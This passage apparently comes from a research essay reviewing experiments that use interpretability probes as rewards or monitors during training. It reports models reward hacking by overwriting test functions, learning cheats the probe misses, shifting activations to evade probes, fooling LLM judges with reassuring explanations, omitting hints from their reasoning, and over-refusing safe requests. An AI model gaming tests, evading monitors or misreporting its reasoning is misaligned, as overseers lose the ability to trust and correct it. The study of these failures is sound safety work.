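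The experiment on harmful requests fits this account well. Training on scores from a frozen copy reduced harmfulness on a standard benchmark from about 0.70 to 0.01, while the original probe's AUROC on the trained model stayed at 0.84 to 0.85. The models also refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests. With longer training, their answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals, which were useless but which the frozen copy, undamaged by training, scored as harmless.

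Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports a more favourable result for an earlier version of the method. Training with rewards from probes reduced hallucinations, and the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. A probe that still works after training could also serve as a guardrail.

### A penalty that usually failed

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report much less success with probes that read the model during training. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. A probe trained on other tasks triggered a penalty when it detected cheating. They repeated the training ten times with the problems in different orders, and most runs still ended in cheating. The trained models solved slightly fewer problems honestly than the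 original model.

The penalty used the probe's score without a gradient through the probe, yet the activations still shifted. Wong and colleagues measured the shift by giving the same text to the trained and original models and comparing the probe's scores. The models first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already missed. Their activations changed only after cheating was common, and the probe then gave lower scores to the same text. Dropping $\nabla_\theta\, c$ therefore doesn't always protect a probe. These experiments don't test the stricter condition, because the probe read the model being trained instead of a frozen copy.

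A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its success. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy did as well as, or better than, real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Because the simulated monitors' mistakes are random, a model can't learn which cheats they will miss, whereas a real probe's mistakes follow patterns that a model could learn.

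Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of cheats and each penalty is 3, cheating earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average. Honest attempts succeed about 35 per cent of the time, so they earn an average of 1.55, or 1.25 if the monitor wrongly penalises a tenth of them. Cheating earns more than honest attempts once the monitor catches fewer than 75 per cent of cheats. A probe's detection rate could start well above that level and fall below it as the model changes how it cheats.

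In the student project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly in a model with half a billion parameters, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward.

Several differences could explain why Goodfire's penalty worked and this one usually didn't. Goodfire's model could easily earn full reward honestly, while Qwen3-4B initially solved only about 20 per cent of its problems. Without any monitor, cheating took over in all of Wong and colleagues' runs on the hard problems and in 60 per cent of runs on easier ones. Training the probe on examples from the same task also helps. A probe trained on cheating from three earlier runs prevented it when those runs were repeated, and suppressed it in new runs even though the activations shifted. But one of Goodfire's directions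 came from other software tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has yet varied these factors within one experiment.

Discarding the runs that the probe flags is gentler than penalising them. In Wong and colleagues' tests, this stopped the shift in activations, but the models still learned forms of cheating that the probe missed. Combining it with easier problems and a lower alarm threshold reduced sycophancy in a medical chatbot by 22 percentage points and performance by about 1 point. The same combination reduced fabrication by only 9 points in a task that rewarded detailed biographies.

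Models also learn to evade monitors other than readouts. When a language model judged the code, the trained models learned to add reassuring explanations and printed test results. Three other judges not used in training also became about 30 percentage points less accurate on the resulting code. It is therefore sensible to keep a separate guardrail out of training, but that guardrail may still lose accuracy.

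### Training written reasoning to match a readout

A readout can also serve as the standard for what a model writes about its own reasoning. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to make their written reasoning agree with a probe on three tasks. The first used questions such as who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is, and the probe tested for the intermediate answer, Justin Bieber. The second added a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, and the probe estimated whether the hint had influenced the answer. The third was two-digit multiplication, where the probe estimated whether the final answer depended on the model's written steps.

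In two of the three training methods, the reward was

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}(B_{\text{CoT}} = B_{\text{INT}})$$

where $B_{\text{CoT}}$ records whether the written reasoning uses the expected strategy, $B_{\text{INT}}$ records whether the probe detects that strategy, and $\lambda$ was 1. The model earned one extra point whenever the two agreed. The remaining method simply trained the model on its own responses in which they agreed.

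Hong and colleagues then tested whether the changes were real by replacing the activation for the intermediate answer, removing the hint or corrupting the written working, and counting how often the model's output changed. The table shows agreement for Qwen3-8B with the best training method, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The last column averages over all three models, using only cases that had moved towards agreement.

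| Task | Agreement before and after | Outputs changed by intervention, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.51 → 0.71 | 61% → 65% |
| Misleading hints | 0.59 → 0.71 | 60% → 63% |
| Multiplication | 0.59 → 0.68 | 29% → 72% |

In multiplication, the models came to rely much more on their written working. On the other two tasks, their dependence on the intermediate answer or the hint hardly changed, so the gains in agreement came mainly from changes in what the models reported. The rise for multiplication is probably exaggerated because the cases were chosen for having already moved towards agreement, and Hong and colleagues report smaller changes across the whole test set. Agreement also improved when they measured it with other tools, so it is less likely that the models had merely learned to match one probe.

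Training on false readouts would teach the model to make false reports. The probes were right 83 to 91 per cent of the time on held-out data. If a probe is right 85 per cent of the time, a perfectly honest model earns the extra point in 85 per cent of cases, while a model that predicts the probe's output, including its mistakes, earns it every time. The largest change on the hint task was that Qwen stopped mentioning hints that, according to the probe, had not influenced its answer. Where the probe was wrong about this, training rewarded the model for leaving out a hint that had influenced its answer.

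A model's answer can get worse even when its report is truthful. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, before training, Llama chose the correct option and didn't mention a hint that favoured another. After training, it mentioned the hint, argued for the correct option and then chose the wrong one "considering the reasoning". The published accuracy for this task comes from questions without hints, so it wouldn't reflect such a change.

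### Training a separate explainer

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate copy of a target model, or another model, to reproduce what interpretability tools had found in the target. The target itself stayed fixed, so the explanations couldn't alter the behaviour they described. The explainer learned to describe SAE features, predict the effect of replacing an activation, and predict whether removing a hint would change the target's answer.

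Wrong labels harmed the explainer less than one might expect. For a Llama model's features, the trained explainer's descriptions predicted the activations slightly better than the labels it had learned from, scoring about 45 out of 100 compared with 43 for the labels. When a description didn't match the label at all, the label was often wrong. Training on many labels can average out unrelated mistakes, but the explainer would probably learn an error that recurs across similar features.

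A copy of the target model usually explained it better than a different model did, which Li and colleagues interpret as privileged access. The evidence for this interpretation is mixed. When predicting the effect of replacing an activation, Llama was exactly right about itself 49 per cent of the time, and Qwen was right about Llama 42 per cent of the time. But a version of the Llama explainer that didn't receive the activation was still right 45 per cent of the time. On the hint task, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, by 33 per cent to 18 per cent.

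Li and colleagues also suggest reversing the method by training a model's behaviour to match an explanation of how it ought to behave, even if it doesn't yet behave that way. If a false readout were used like this, training would push the model to behave as the readout described. For example, if the readout wrongly attributed a good answer to a user's hint, training could make the model depend on hints it had previously ignored.
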